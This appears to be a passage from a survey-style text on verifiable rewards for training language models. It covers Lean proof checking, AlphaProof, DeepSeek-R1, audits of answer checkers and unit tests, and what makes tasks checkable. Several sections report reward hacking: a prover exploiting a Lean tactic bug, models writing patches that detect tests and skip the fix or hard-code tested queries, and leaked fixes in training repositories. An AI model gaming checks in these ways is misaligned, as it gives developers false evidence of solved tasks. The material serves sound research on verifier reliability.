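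Checking a proof requires further precautions when the person submitting it may want to cheat. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, and it counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. For these it recommends the tool comparator. Someone trustworthy writes a file with the theorem but no proof, and the other party submits a file with the proof. Comparator checks that the theorem statements in the two files match exactly, including every definition they depend on, and that the proof uses only permitted axioms. It builds the proof in an isolated environment and can pass the result to several independently written kernels.

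The need for more than one kernel became clear in July 2026. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), a bug let a malicious program make the official kernel accept a proof of "False", from which any theorem follows. An independent kernel called nanoda did not share the bug. But *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug 14576* describes a set of files on the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, that passed the official kernel and also a week-old version of nanoda, which had an unrelated bug. The fault was in the software, not in Lean's logic, and both kernels have since received fixes.

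Trained systems have also benefited from loopholes around the kernel. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a bug in older versions of Lean that let one tactic report success although the kernel had not checked the theorem in the ordinary way. At least three published proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained by reinforcement learning, depended on this bug. Three proofs are too few to show how often training had rewarded the trick, but they show that a prover can find such a gap and that its developers can miss it. They are also a counterexample to an earlier survey, mentioned by Gupta and Joshi, that presents RLVR as effectively eliminating reward hacking because a policy cannot trick a compiler or a proof checker.

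### AlphaProof

In *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe AlphaProof, which applies AlphaZero's method to Lean. The situation is the current state of a proof, which consists of the available facts and the goals still to prove. An action is a tactic, written as text. Lean runs the tactic and returns the new state, much as the rules of chess determine the position after a move.

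AlphaProof receives a reward of −1 for each tactic, so a shorter proof has a higher total reward. If a tactic splits the goal into parts that all need proof, the total counts only the longest branch. For example, if one part takes three more tactics and the other takes seven, the total from that point is −7 rather than −10. This encourages AlphaProof to split problems into parts of similar difficulty. A network with 3 billion parameters outputs candidate tactics and an estimate of how many steps remain, and a tree search uses both. Only proofs and disproofs that Lean accepts go into the training data.

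A chess program can play any number of training games from a single starting position, but a theorem prover needs a supply of problems. People had written far too few in Lean, so Hubert and colleagues trained a version of Google's Gemini model to translate problems from ordinary language. The model translated each problem several times, turning about 1 million problems into about 80 million formal statements. The translation took roughly 100,000 chip-days of computing, more than the 80,000 used for the main reinforcement learning.

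Many of the translations were wrong. On 50 representative problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the translator's first attempt was correct 60% of the time overall and only 33% of the time in combinatorics. These errors did little harm to training, because AlphaProof tried to prove some statements and disprove others. A mistranslated problem is still a precise statement, and Lean can still correctly check a proof or disproof of it, so AlphaProof could still learn from it.

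Unlike AlphaZero, which started from nothing, AlphaProof began with a network trained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, and then on about 300,000 steps from proofs that people had written in Lean. During reinforcement learning, the system favoured problems that it solved on some attempts and failed on others. Like DAPO's practice of discarding groups of attempts that all succeed or all fail, this avoids using computation on problems that offer nothing to learn.

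For the hardest problems, AlphaProof does further training while it attempts a solution. Gemini writes hundreds of thousands of variants of the problem, such as simpler cases and possible intermediate steps, for AlphaProof to train on.

Hubert and colleagues tested AlphaProof on the 2024 Olympiad, after freezing the system before the problems came out. Experts translated the five problems outside geometry into Lean by hand, though they failed to translate one combinatorics problem on the first day. For problems that required an answer as well as a proof, Gemini suggested 500 candidate answers, and AlphaProof refuted most of the wrong ones. On one problem it eliminated 99% of them, within ten minutes of search for each. It then proved three of the five theorems, after two to three days of extra training on each, including the hardest problem of the competition, which only five human contestants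 solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together the two systems scored 28 points out of 42, equivalent to a silver medal and one point short of gold.

Human contestants have nine hours over two days and must read the problems themselves, so the score is not directly comparable with theirs. The proofs are still certain, because Lean accepted them, and two mathematicians, Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, gave each one full marks. On a larger set of past Olympiad problems, AlphaProof proved about three quarters of those in number theory and algebra but only a fifth of those in combinatorics. The translator also did worst on combinatorics. Poor translations may have left AlphaProof with less useful practice in that subject, or the subject may be harder to express and prove in Lean.

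Most training on mathematics uses simpler checks than Lean, such as comparing a final number with an answer key. Developers use learned graders for proofs in ordinary language. Checking a proof in Lean is more reliable than either method, but someone has to write the formal statement first.

### Proving the wrong statement

The kernel certifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, but it cannot check whether that statement matches what its writer meant. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. The statement "a − b + b = a for all natural numbers a and b" is therefore false in Lean, since 2 − 3 + 3 equals 3. Division by zero also gives 0. These conventions avoid treating such cases as errors, but a translator who forgets them can change the meaning of a problem without any warning.

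Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited five widely used collections of formal problems, together with their revised versions and copies. Their checking programs produced 4,833 findings across 10,318 statements. Most are only warnings, such as a division with no condition to exclude zero, and the same fault can appear again in each copy of a collection, so the total is not an error rate. For 398 findings, the programs proved a defect mechanically, for example by finding a counterexample to the supposed theorem or showing that its assumptions can never all hold. ProverBench accounts for 208 of these, largely because of 199 flagged uses of axioms or unfinished proofs. Lean accepts an axiom without proof, so a prover can "solve" a problem stated as an axiom by citing the problem itself.

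These defects can lower or raise test scores. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested two provers on 20 statements that were impossible to prove as written. The provers solved none of them, but after the statements were corrected by hand, one solved three and the other solved two. Other statements were too easy because the translation had dropped a condition or half of the question. Contradictory assumptions also let a trivial proof pass, because any conclusion follows from them. A system called Aristotle "solved" a problem of the mathematician Paul Erdős by proving a formal version weaker than what Erdős had intended. Nobody had noticed the mistake in the formal version until the trivial proof appeared.

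Such a proof is a systematic false positive for the intended problem. The kernel will accept it every time, and a policy trained on that statement would learn to repeat it. Even a flawless checker would not prevent this, because the error occurs before the checker runs.

The problem is worst when a model writes the statement as well as the proof. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) reports an audit of 314 statements that had been translated from ordinary problems and then proved. About 74% were true and not trivial, but only an estimated 43% captured the original problem. For a problem whose answer is 129, one translation was "there is a number greater than 125 that equals 129", which is true but has nothing to do with why 129 is the answer. The 43% estimate is rough because it rests on 45 examples judged by one person.

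Experts also make mistakes when translating theorems into formal statements. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), people translated 50 theorems from a leading journal, and others reviewed the results. AI models then checked the reviewed statements and found mistakes in 11 of them. For another seven, the models found that the published paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. The team fixed the mistakes before release. A larger public collection of 3,604 formal statements had received 511 corrections of this kind by October 2026.

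Even so, Lean greatly reduces the human judgement that training requires. A person rewarding written arguments by hand has to judge every attempt, whereas with Lean they judge one statement, usually a short one, and the kernel checks any number of attempts to prove it. This is a strong example of the asymmetry between checking and doing that Leike and colleagues relied on. A person still has to judge whether the formal statement matches the intended meaning, because no proof checker can do that.

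### The proofs of 2026

In November and December 2026, AI systems settled several of the best-known open questions in mathematics with computer-checked proofs. Aaronson reports that the Anthropic and OpenAI proofs of VP ≠ VNP both come with Lean versions. The result concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities computed from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Larger tables follow the same pattern, with minus signs in the determinant and none in the permanent. There are fast ways to compute the determinant of a large table, but the proofs show that no method using only a polynomial number of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent.

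OpenAI also disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, as Huiberts (2026) reports in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*. The conjecture held that any two corners of a polyhedron, a solid with flat faces in any number of dimensions, are connected by a path of edges whose length grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the polyhedron's description. The disproof passed verification in Lean.

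Linear operators generalise matrices to spaces with infinitely many dimensions. The invariant subspace problem is whether every bounded operator on a standard space of this kind (a separable complex Hilbert space) maps some smaller closed subspace, other than the zero space, into itself. On 2 December, Anthropic published a five-page paper with a counterexample, so the answer is no. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, an article in Matemáticas y sus fronteras (2026), reports that an internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

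These questions have short, standard statements that many specialists can compare with the formal versions, so there is much less room for mistranslation than in a collection of 80 million machine-made problems. The results also show how far AI mathematics has come since AlphaProof needed days for an Olympiad problem. They are weaker evidence about training, because AlphaProof learned from Lean's feedback, whereas these reports describe the use of proof checkers on finished proofs, and a model can write a proof that passes Lean without having trained against it.

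Some mathematicians object to the goal itself. In September 2026, before these proofs appeared, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao and colleagues, 2026). They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but objected to AI companies treating famous problems as a benchmark. They said this harms mathematics because solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. In *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, Harris (2026) likewise calls expanding human understanding the primary goal of the discipline.

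The number of solved problems can become a poor measure of mathematical progress, much as the score in CoastRunners was a poor measure of racing. When people did all the solving, a new proof usually meant that at least its author understood why the theorem was true, so the count was a reasonable guide to progress. A system that produces proofs directly can weaken that connection, because Lean would accept a correct proof even if it taught nobody anything. Specialists may still learn from the system's proofs, for example by studying a five-page counterexample.

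Hubert and colleagues note that AlphaProof is limited to a fixed library of concepts, while research mathematics also requires new ones. They regard mathematical taste, interest and beauty as open research questions. Lean can confirm that a new definition is well formed and that the theorems about it hold, but mathematicians have to judge whether the definition is worth having, and they may disagree.

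## Answer keys and unit tests: audits of approximate verifiers

Most problems people bring to a language model have neither the rules of a game nor a formal statement in Lean. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy saw this as a serious obstacle in August 2024 remarks quoted by Willison (2024). He called the reward model in RLHF "just a vibe check" because it gives high scores to answers people tend to like, whether or not they solve the problem. He added that developers can't run RLHF for long, since the policy quickly learns to game the reward model.

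Karpathy compared this with AlphaGo, which learned from games it won and lost. According to The Decoder, he then imagined DeepMind using RLHF instead. People would have compared board positions and picked the ones they preferred, and DeepMind would have trained a reward model to imitate about 100,000 of these choices. The resulting program might have aimed for positions people admire rather than positions that win.

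Karpathy thought real rewards for open-ended tasks were very hard to get. His examples were summarising an article, answering a slightly ambiguous question about installing software, telling a joke, and rewriting Java code in Python. The code rewrite is easier to check than the others, because a program can run both versions on the same inputs and compare the results.

### DeepSeek-R1

Five months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek showed how much a language model could gain from simple checks. Its report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes a first model, R1-Zero, which went from general training on text to reinforcement learning without the usual stage of imitating good answers. At each GRPO step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions.

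R1-Zero's training used two equally weighted rewards. The accuracy reward depended on the final result. For mathematics, the policy had to put its answer in a set place, such as a box, where a program could compare it with the key. For competition programming, a program ran the code on test cases. The format reward required the policy to put its reasoning between two tags, but neither reward depended on whether that reasoning was sound.

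During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It reached 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common answer from several attempts. The model also began to write longer solutions in which it checked its work and tried other approaches, although DeepSeek did not directly reward any of this.

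DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen policies hack them during large-scale training. Retraining the reward model would also have taken more computing power and complicated the process. This is an observation from practice, not a controlled comparison on the same mathematics problems.

R1-Zero's solutions were hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. For the final model, R1, DeepSeek therefore brought back learned rewards for general requests. It trained a helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of answers and a safety model on 106,000 labelled answers. Another DeepSeek model, rather than people, supplied the helpfulness preferences. DeepSeek used these rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because it found that using them for longer could lead to reward hacking.

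That stage raised R1's score on ArenaHard, a test of general helpfulness, from 75.6 to 92.3, while its AIME score barely changed. The ArenaHard gain is hard to interpret because DeepSeek had collected the helpfulness preferences using ArenaHard's prompt format. DeepSeek's conclusion about open-ended work was close to Karpathy's. DeepSeek expected reinforcement learning to surpass people wherever a verifier can judge the result, but thought a dependable reward for tasks such as writing was difficult to build.

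AIME is also unusually easy to mark, since every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A checker can more easily make mistakes on other problems. In *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025) were as confident about compilers as they were about proof checkers, although the DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proofs contradict their confidence in proof checkers. But a compiler only confirms that code is well formed, and the reward for code usually depends on tests.

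### The survey of verifier errors

Gupta and Joshi collected the evidence on how often such checks fail. They searched for studies published up to September 2026, followed the references of four of them, and read the remaining candidates in full. They kept 58 studies that train or evaluate a language model with an automatic reward and that measure, analyse, reduce or exploit errors in that reward. Reward models fitted to human preferences were mostly outside their scope.

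The studies use different models and standards, so Gupta and Joshi compare the direction of errors rather than their exact size. The evidence is also narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that train a policy use a Qwen model and most of the tasks are mathematical.

Every audit needs a standard that is more trustworthy than the verifier. For mathematics, this can be the answer rewritten in a way that cannot change its value. For code, it can be a larger set of tests or the fix that a project adopted. These standards also have faults, and several published error rates depend heavily on how the auditors handled those faults.

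### How answer matching fails

Suppose an answer key contains 1/2 and the policy answers 0.5. If the checking program compares characters, the two strings differ and the policy gets no reward. If it converts both to numbers, they are equal and it accepts the answer. A third method treats both as formulas, subtracts one from the other and accepts the answer because the result is zero.

Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested four widely used checkers on 4,990 reference answers and rewritings of them with the same mathematical value, so any rejection was an error and no one had to judge whether it was. One checker rejected 19% of the rewritings between fractions and decimals, and another rejected 25%. Two configurations of one popular library accepted 1/2 but rejected the same fraction followed by a full stop. In one of these configurations, spaces, line breaks and punctuation caused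 93% of the failures on forms it was supposed to handle.

Overall, the four checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritings, so the same answers can earn very different rewards depending on a setting that papers rarely report. These percentages are not error rates for real answers, because a model doesn't produce every rewriting equally often.

A checker that converts answers to numbers can accept wrong ones, because it has to allow some difference for decimals that only approximate fractions such as 1/3. One of Xin's checkers allows a difference of one part in 10,000. An answer of 9,001 fails when the key is 9,000, because it is off by 0.011%, but 10,001 passes when the key is 10,000, because it is off by exactly 0.01%. In Xin's tests, this checker rejected every answer that was off by one when the key was below 10,000 and accepted every one when the key was 10,000 or more.

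Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, took 1,000 problems from each of four mathematics collections and had models write two solutions to each problem. GPT-4o labelled the 8,000 solutions as right or wrong, and its labels agreed closely with human labels on a sample of 1,000. Huang and colleagues then ran three common checkers on the solutions from one strong model.

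Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right, and recall is the share of right answers that the checker accepts. Precision was above 99% for all three checkers, but recall averaged only 86% and fell to 78% on the hardest collection. If half of 1,000 answers are right, a checker with average recall would reward about 430 right answers and about four wrong ones, giving a Youden's index, J, of about 0.85.

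Gupta and Joshi summarise this study's recall figures as 0.86 to 0.93 on mathematics and 0.35 to 0.58 on general science. Such checkers cannot match "3 hours" with "180 minutes". One of the three had a recall of 0.47 on science questions, so its J there cannot be higher than 0.47.

Recall was also lower on answers from stronger models. Huang and colleagues explain that stronger models solve harder problems, whose answers are more complicated and harder to match. A checker may therefore miss more correct answers as the policy improves.

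*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) started instead with the answers a checker had rejected. A model wrote four answers to each of more than 250,000 problems, and a widely used checker rejected about 226,000 answers that were in the required format. Two other language models reviewed the rejected answers, and both judged 87,000 of them, or 38.5%, to be right. Xu and colleagues checked 200 of these by hand and agreed with all but one. The most common cause of the mistaken rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the key, followed by differences in formatting and notation.

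The 38.5% is a share of rejected answers, although the paper's abstract presents it as a share of all answers. The 87,000 are less than 9% of the roughly one million answers. If nearly all the accepted answers were right, the checker rejected at least 10% of the right answers, close to the 14% Huang and colleagues found.

### How unit tests fail

Unit tests mostly err in the other direction, by accepting incorrect code. HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python tasks, originally had about ten tests per task. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) increased the average to 764. ChatGPT suggested inputs for each task, a program varied them to produce many more, and a reference solution supplied the expected outputs.

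In one task, a program must return the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. ChatGPT wrote a program that sorted the elements and then converted them to a Python set, which doesn't preserve order. The program passed the original tests because the elements happened to come out in the right order. It failed an added test in which both lists were 6, 8, 1.

With the extra tests, GPT-4's pass rate fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, because 20 of the 145 programs that had passed now failed. Across 26 models, the largest relative fall was between 19.3% and 28.9%, depending on how many attempts each model had. Liu, Xia and colleagues also found defects in 18 of the original reference solutions, including a date checker that rejected 31 December 1999.

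MBPP, another set of short Python problems, has about three tests per problem, and its extended version has about 105. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* reports that, before training, 15.3% of a small model's programs that passed the original tests were false positives. During training, the original tests rewarded 2,821 programs that the extended tests rejected. On inspection, only 47.6% of these contained real bugs. In other cases the extended tests were at fault, for example because they rejected correct code or used an input that the problem did not allow. An earlier version of the inspection rules had put the share at 69%.

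SWE-bench Verified is closer to professional programming. In each of its 500 tasks, the policy gets a real software project and a report of a problem in it, and has to write a patch. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) explains that the benchmark runs only the test files that the project's developers changed in their own fix. A patch that breaks something else can therefore pass.

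In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) gave the model Claude Sonnet 4 the problem report, the tests and the beginning of the real fix, and asked for patches that pass without solving the problem. The model succeeded on 11 of 49 sampled tasks (22.4%). Rajan first counted 14 tasks, but later compared the patches' behaviour with that of the real fix and found that on three tasks, the only "wrong" patches that passed were the real fix itself. Gupta and Joshi report the higher figure, 28.5%, which comes from an early version of the paper.

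Some of the remaining patches were plainly dishonest. One checked whether a particular test was calling the code and, if so, skipped the fix. Others may be acceptable alternatives, because a patch can behave differently from the real fix without being wrong. The rate falls to 8.2% if we count only differences on inputs that the problem report mentions. The 49 tasks also come from just two of the benchmark's 12 projects.

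The result depends on the attacker as well as the tests. With a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, the share of tasks with a passing patch that differs from the real fix rose to 57.8%, averaged over three runs. The share was 32.0% when the same model could not see the real fix.

Ordinary attempts exploit weak tests much less often. Rajan examined 873 patches that had passed the tests used to filter an open coding model's training data. A model reviewer judged 6.9% of them to be wrong fixes, with a range of 6.4% to 10.5% across three reviews. In a newer collection, the rate was 2.3%. No person labelled any of these patches. These rates describe attempts that mostly aim to solve the problem, but a policy could find the exploits counted in the attack figures if training pushed it towards weak tests.

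Repairing the tests helps, but doesn't remove every loophole. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro, another benchmark of this type, spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks. Rajan then sampled 100 tasks from the repaired version and found wrong patches that passed the tests for 23 of them. One patch was supposed to rewrite database queries in general, but contained only a table of the 16 queries in the tests.

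### Why the direction differs

A checker with an answer key rewards only answers it can match to the key, so it seldom accepts a wrong answer but rejects right ones in a form its author did not foresee. Unit tests, by contrast, reject only outputs that fail a test, so they accept mistakes their author did not foresee.

A test's reliability also depends on who wrote it. Developers usually write tests to confirm that their own fix works and to catch later changes that break it. They know what the code should do, but have little reason to expect a patch designed to recognise the tests. A language model writing tests for someone else's project can easily get names or expected behaviour wrong, which makes a correct program fail.

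Rajan measured this by asking a model to write tests that would block the wrong patches. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed on the project's real fix. Some imported code from the wrong place, and one required the opposite of what the documentation described. Running each new test on the real fix catches these mistakes, but it doesn't catch tests so specific to that fix that they reject other correct solutions.

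Tests written by people can also be too strict. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks, in which the tests for at least 59.4% of the tasks rejected correct solutions. The audit covered only hard tasks, so the percentage is weak evidence about the benchmark as a whole.

Gupta and Joshi likewise conclude that the direction of error depends more on what a verifier checks and who built it than on its type. In one of their examples, a model is supposed to solve logic puzzles by finding a general rule that classifies a set of items. The fixed, rule-based checker tested only the classifications that follow from the rule, not the rule itself. It therefore accepted answers that just listed the classifications, as one model's did on up to 74% of the hard puzzles.

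### From fixed outputs to training

Most of these rates describe outputs that researchers collected once, but a policy's outputs change during training. When Xu and colleagues followed training runs, the checker wrongly rejected about 20% of all attempts, compared with less than 9% in their original collection. Part of the difference may be because they chose hard problems for the training runs.

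An audit before training can still be useful. In the MBPP study, 16 sample programs per problem were enough to predict fairly well which problems would later reward false positives, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Such an audit only covers mistakes the policy already makes. Gupta and Joshi suspect that fixed audits understate how often a policy will produce false positives it can exploit, but they found no study that measured this directly during reinforcement learning.

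*Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on a recent AI system, describes an audit of the training tasks in advance but says that "the real test came during training". Over the run, the developers made 305 fixes across 114 collections of code for those tasks. Some tasks had no problem statement. Others leaked the answer. For example, SWE-Gym, a public set of programming tasks, left the official fix in the project's version history, where a policy could find and copy it. An audit that only compares patches with the official fix would find no error, because the copied patch is correct and should pass the tests. But the reward teaches the policy to look up the fix instead of working it out.

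## Ordinary work: studies of what a program can check

The answer keys and tests in those audits belong to tasks that somebody had already made easy to score. Most paid work has not been made easy to score. In 2025 two AI researchers each proposed a general account of which tasks developers can train AI systems to do well, and the deciding factor in both was the ability to check the results.

### Verifier's law and Karpathy's conditions

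In July 2025 Wei proposed "verifier's law", the idea that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI system to do it. He also predicted that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Wei considers a task verifiable to the extent that it has five properties: everyone agrees on which solutions are good, a check takes a few seconds at most, many checks can run at once, the result closely follows the real quality of the solution (which he calls low noise), and the check can rank solutions instead of only sorting them into right and wrong. Even pass-or-fail checks can meet the last condition, because averaging their results over many problems gives a graded score.

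Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, whereas a sudoku is easier to check than to solve. Understanding someone else's data-processing program also often takes about as much work as writing one. Some claims are far harder to check than to make. In Wei's example, anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years.

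None of the five properties concerns whether checking takes less effort than solving. Checking the 900-digit sum is no easier than doing it, but a computer can check it almost instantly, so developers could train a language model on millions of such sums. For training, a check must be accurate and take little effort, but it need not take less effort than solving. The comparison matters when the policy does something its developers cannot do themselves, which was the case that concerned Leike and colleagues.

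Wei supports the law with the history of benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Most are easy to verify, and AI systems have solved most of them. But he also observes that virtually all popular benchmarks of the past ten years have the first four properties, because a benchmark without them would struggle to become popular, so there are almost no popular, hard-to-check benchmarks for comparison. The benchmark record and the mathematical proofs of 2026 support his prediction about checkable tasks, but the record is weak evidence of how far AI lags on other tasks. The prediction is also hard to refute, since anyone can call an unsolved problem unsolvable or ask for more time. Wei does set a rough deadline, expecting AI to solve any solvable problem with all five properties within a few years.

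Google's AlphaEvolve proposes solutions to a problem, scores them with a program and tries to improve on the best ones. One such problem is to find the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons with sides of length 1. Of any two valid attempts, the one with the smaller outer hexagon is better. AlphaEvolve needs to solve only this one problem, so its solution doesn't have to be useful for anything else. Ordinary work usually needs solutions that also help with new cases. A clinic, for example, needs advice for its next patient rather than an ever better answer for the last one.

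Karpathy's *Verifiability* (November 2025) compares AI with earlier computing. In the 1980s, programmers could automate tasks they could specify step by step, such as bookkeeping. Neural networks let developers automate tasks they can verify, because the network can practise them. To practise, the system must be able to start a new attempt (the task is resettable), make many attempts (efficient), and receive an automated reward for each (rewardable). Otherwise, developers have to rely on imitation, which Karpathy considers weaker, or hope that skills carry over from other tasks.

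These conditions do not include Wei's requirement of low noise. Read literally, they would let a reward model make any task rewardable, although Karpathy had dismissed such models as a vibe check the year before. His examples of verifiable tasks include mathematics, code and the amount of time people spend watching videos. A program can measure viewing time exactly, but viewing time, like the score in CoastRunners, can rise without the intended result. A policy trained to increase it may learn to hold people's attention without giving them anything they value.

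### Advising a patient

Suppose a 70-year-old woman with a worn knee asks a language model whether she should have the knee replaced. To train the model on such questions, developers need a way to reward good answers.

Whether an answer is good depends on what she wants. She may care most about kneeling in her garden, or about looking after her husband during the weeks when she would be recovering. Her question mentions neither, and she may not have worked out how much pain she would put up with to avoid an operation. Two surgeons who know the same evidence can advise her differently because they weigh these things differently. Her case therefore lacks the first item on Wei's list, agreement on which solutions are good, even before a program tries to check an answer.

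The obvious way to check advice is to ask the person later whether she is glad she took it, which takes a year or more. She also can't go back and try the opposite advice. A hospital wouldn't let a policy give eight different answers to eight similar patients so that GRPO could compute a group average.

Her later satisfaction would also be a noisy signal. Suppose 80% of patients who get good advice are satisfied a year later, compared with 70% of those who get bad advice, because many knees improve either way. Satisfaction would then have a false negative rate of 20% and a false positive rate of 70% as a verifier, giving a Youden's index, J, of only 0.10. A trial would need about 290 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. A developer training a policy on short programs can collect that many test results in minutes.

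Developers can avoid the wait by asking doctors to grade the answers, but each grade has to combine several qualities. One answer may be accurate about the risks of surgery but too long for a worried person to take in, while another may be kind and clear but leave out the signs of infection. To rank them, somebody has to decide how much weight to give each quality, and doctors who agree on every fact may still decide differently. Asking doctors which answer they prefer, as in RLHF, gives a ranking without anyone stating those weights, so the reward model has to infer them from the choices.

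A strategy memo is similarly hard to check. The company that follows it sees only one outcome, perhaps years later, and even a good plan can fail because of a recession.

### Making a task checkable in advance

Developers can remove some of these obstacles by preparing in advance. As Wei points out, an answer key makes a hard competition problem trivial to check, and a thorough set of tests does much the same for code. Sometimes preparation helps only a little. If the task is to name a Dutch footballer, a list of famous ones speeds up checking, but somebody still has to look up any player not on it.

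In *Rethinking verifiability*, Kim distinguishes problems that a program can check directly from problems that it can check only with privileged information, such as the known answer. A program can check a sudoku from the grid alone, but it needs an answer key for most mathematics competition problems. Someone must know the answer to write the key, so developers who train on such problems are hoping that the policy will do as well on problems without one. AlphaEvolve and AlphaProof can work directly on unsolved problems because their checkers do not need the solution in advance.

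A simulator, like the one for the cart and pole, replaces real trials with a model of how the world responds, so the policy can make millions of attempts. Developers could also build a simulated patient, but the policy would learn to satisfy the simulation, which would include only the knowledge and wishes its designers had thought to give it. A formal specification, such as a theorem stated in Lean, allows the strictest check, but the specification may not capture the intended meaning.

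Keles observes that a mechanical check covers only facts that somebody has stated. People use such checks in their work but typically consider more than the checks cover. He doubts that any two people would write the same tests for the same system, which suggests that a set of tests reflects what one person thought mattered.

SWE-bench Verified grades code with tests that developers wrote for another purpose. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the benchmark uses two sets of tests from each software project. One set fails before the project's own fix and should pass afterwards, and the other should pass both before and after. OpenAI notes that the problem reports, tests and fixes often came out of long exchanges between developers. The tests may therefore validate one particular change, whereas a benchmark needs tests that any good solution could pass. Epoch AI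 estimated that only 5% to 10% of the tasks are wrong, ambiguous or impossible. Even on a task without these faults, code can pass the tests and still be unfit for the project.

### Code that passes and code that maintainers accept

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has measured this difference twice. For the *Research Update* (2025), an agent (a model that can run commands and edit files on its own) attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent, built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, could not see the developers' tests, and its code passed them 38% of the time. METR excluded several runs because the agent had found the human solution on GitHub.

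METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the agent's attempts, each on a different task. Four had passed the tests, but none of the 15 was ready to merge into the project without substantial further work. All four passing attempts lacked adequate tests of their own. Three had formatting or similar faults, three had poor documentation, and two had other quality problems, such as code that was hard to maintain. One of the four did not implement the main functionality correctly. METR estimated that the passing attempts would take 26 minutes to fix on average.

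Except in the main function, the attempts that failed the tests had these faults about as often as those that passed. Passing was therefore a poor predictor of the other qualities, although four attempts are far too few to measure the relationship. A reward based on those tests would not reward the policy for improving its documentation.

A program could check some of what the tests missed. Standard tools detect formatting errors and measure how much of the code a set of tests runs, so developers could easily add both checks to the reward. It is much harder to write a program that decides whether documentation is clear or whether the next developer will understand the code. The gap METR found comes partly from checks that nobody had included and partly from qualities that are hard to check automatically.

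In a follow-up, *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR had four maintainers from three software projects review 296 patches by five models, without telling them who or what had written each one. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project.) The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before, and accepted 68% of them. To adjust for this strictness, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets a score of 50%.

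Even with that allowance, the models scored on average 24 percentage points lower in maintainers' reviews than on the benchmark's tests, and maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed. They rejected some for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, and others because they broke code elsewhere or failed to solve the reported problem. The acceptance rate barely rose from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Opus, but many tasks went from failing the tests to passing them with poor-quality code.

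Dividing by 0.68 corrects for good patches that reviewers reject. If reviewers also accept some bad patches, the corrected score overstates the models' ability. The models were also at a disadvantage, because each had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR expects that better instructions could resolve many of the quality problems. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025, so the percentages are a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

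The maintainers also looked at patches that had failed the tests and found a valid patch for only one of 27 tasks. This rate is far lower than in the OpenAI audit that Rajan cites, which covered only hard tasks.

METR suggested in its first study that training on verifiable rewards might make models better at tasks a program can score than at other tasks. If so, the gap between test scores and maintainers' acceptance rates might grow over time. In the follow-up, the acceptance rate improved 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. But among models that were the best available at their release, the difference was only 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The data are too limited to tell whether the gap is growing.

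### When experts set the standard

The maintainers turned down about a third of the human patches that their own projects had once accepted. Such disagreement limits how well any reward can match expert judgement, and it also occurs outside software. GDPval, a test that OpenAI published in 2025, contains tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Experts from each occupation compared work by people with work by models, without knowing which was which. Two experts agreed 71% of the time. An automated grader that OpenAI trained to predict the experts' judgements matched them 66% of the time.

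A five-point difference sounds small, but two experts who tossed coins would already agree half the time. Suppose every comparison has a better answer, leave out ties, and let each expert find the better answer with probability q, independently of the other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

q² + (1 − q)² = 0.71

which gives a q of about 0.82. To agree with such experts 66% of the time, a grader whose errors were also independent would have to be right about 75% of the time. It would then be wrong in 25% of comparisons, against 18% for an expert.

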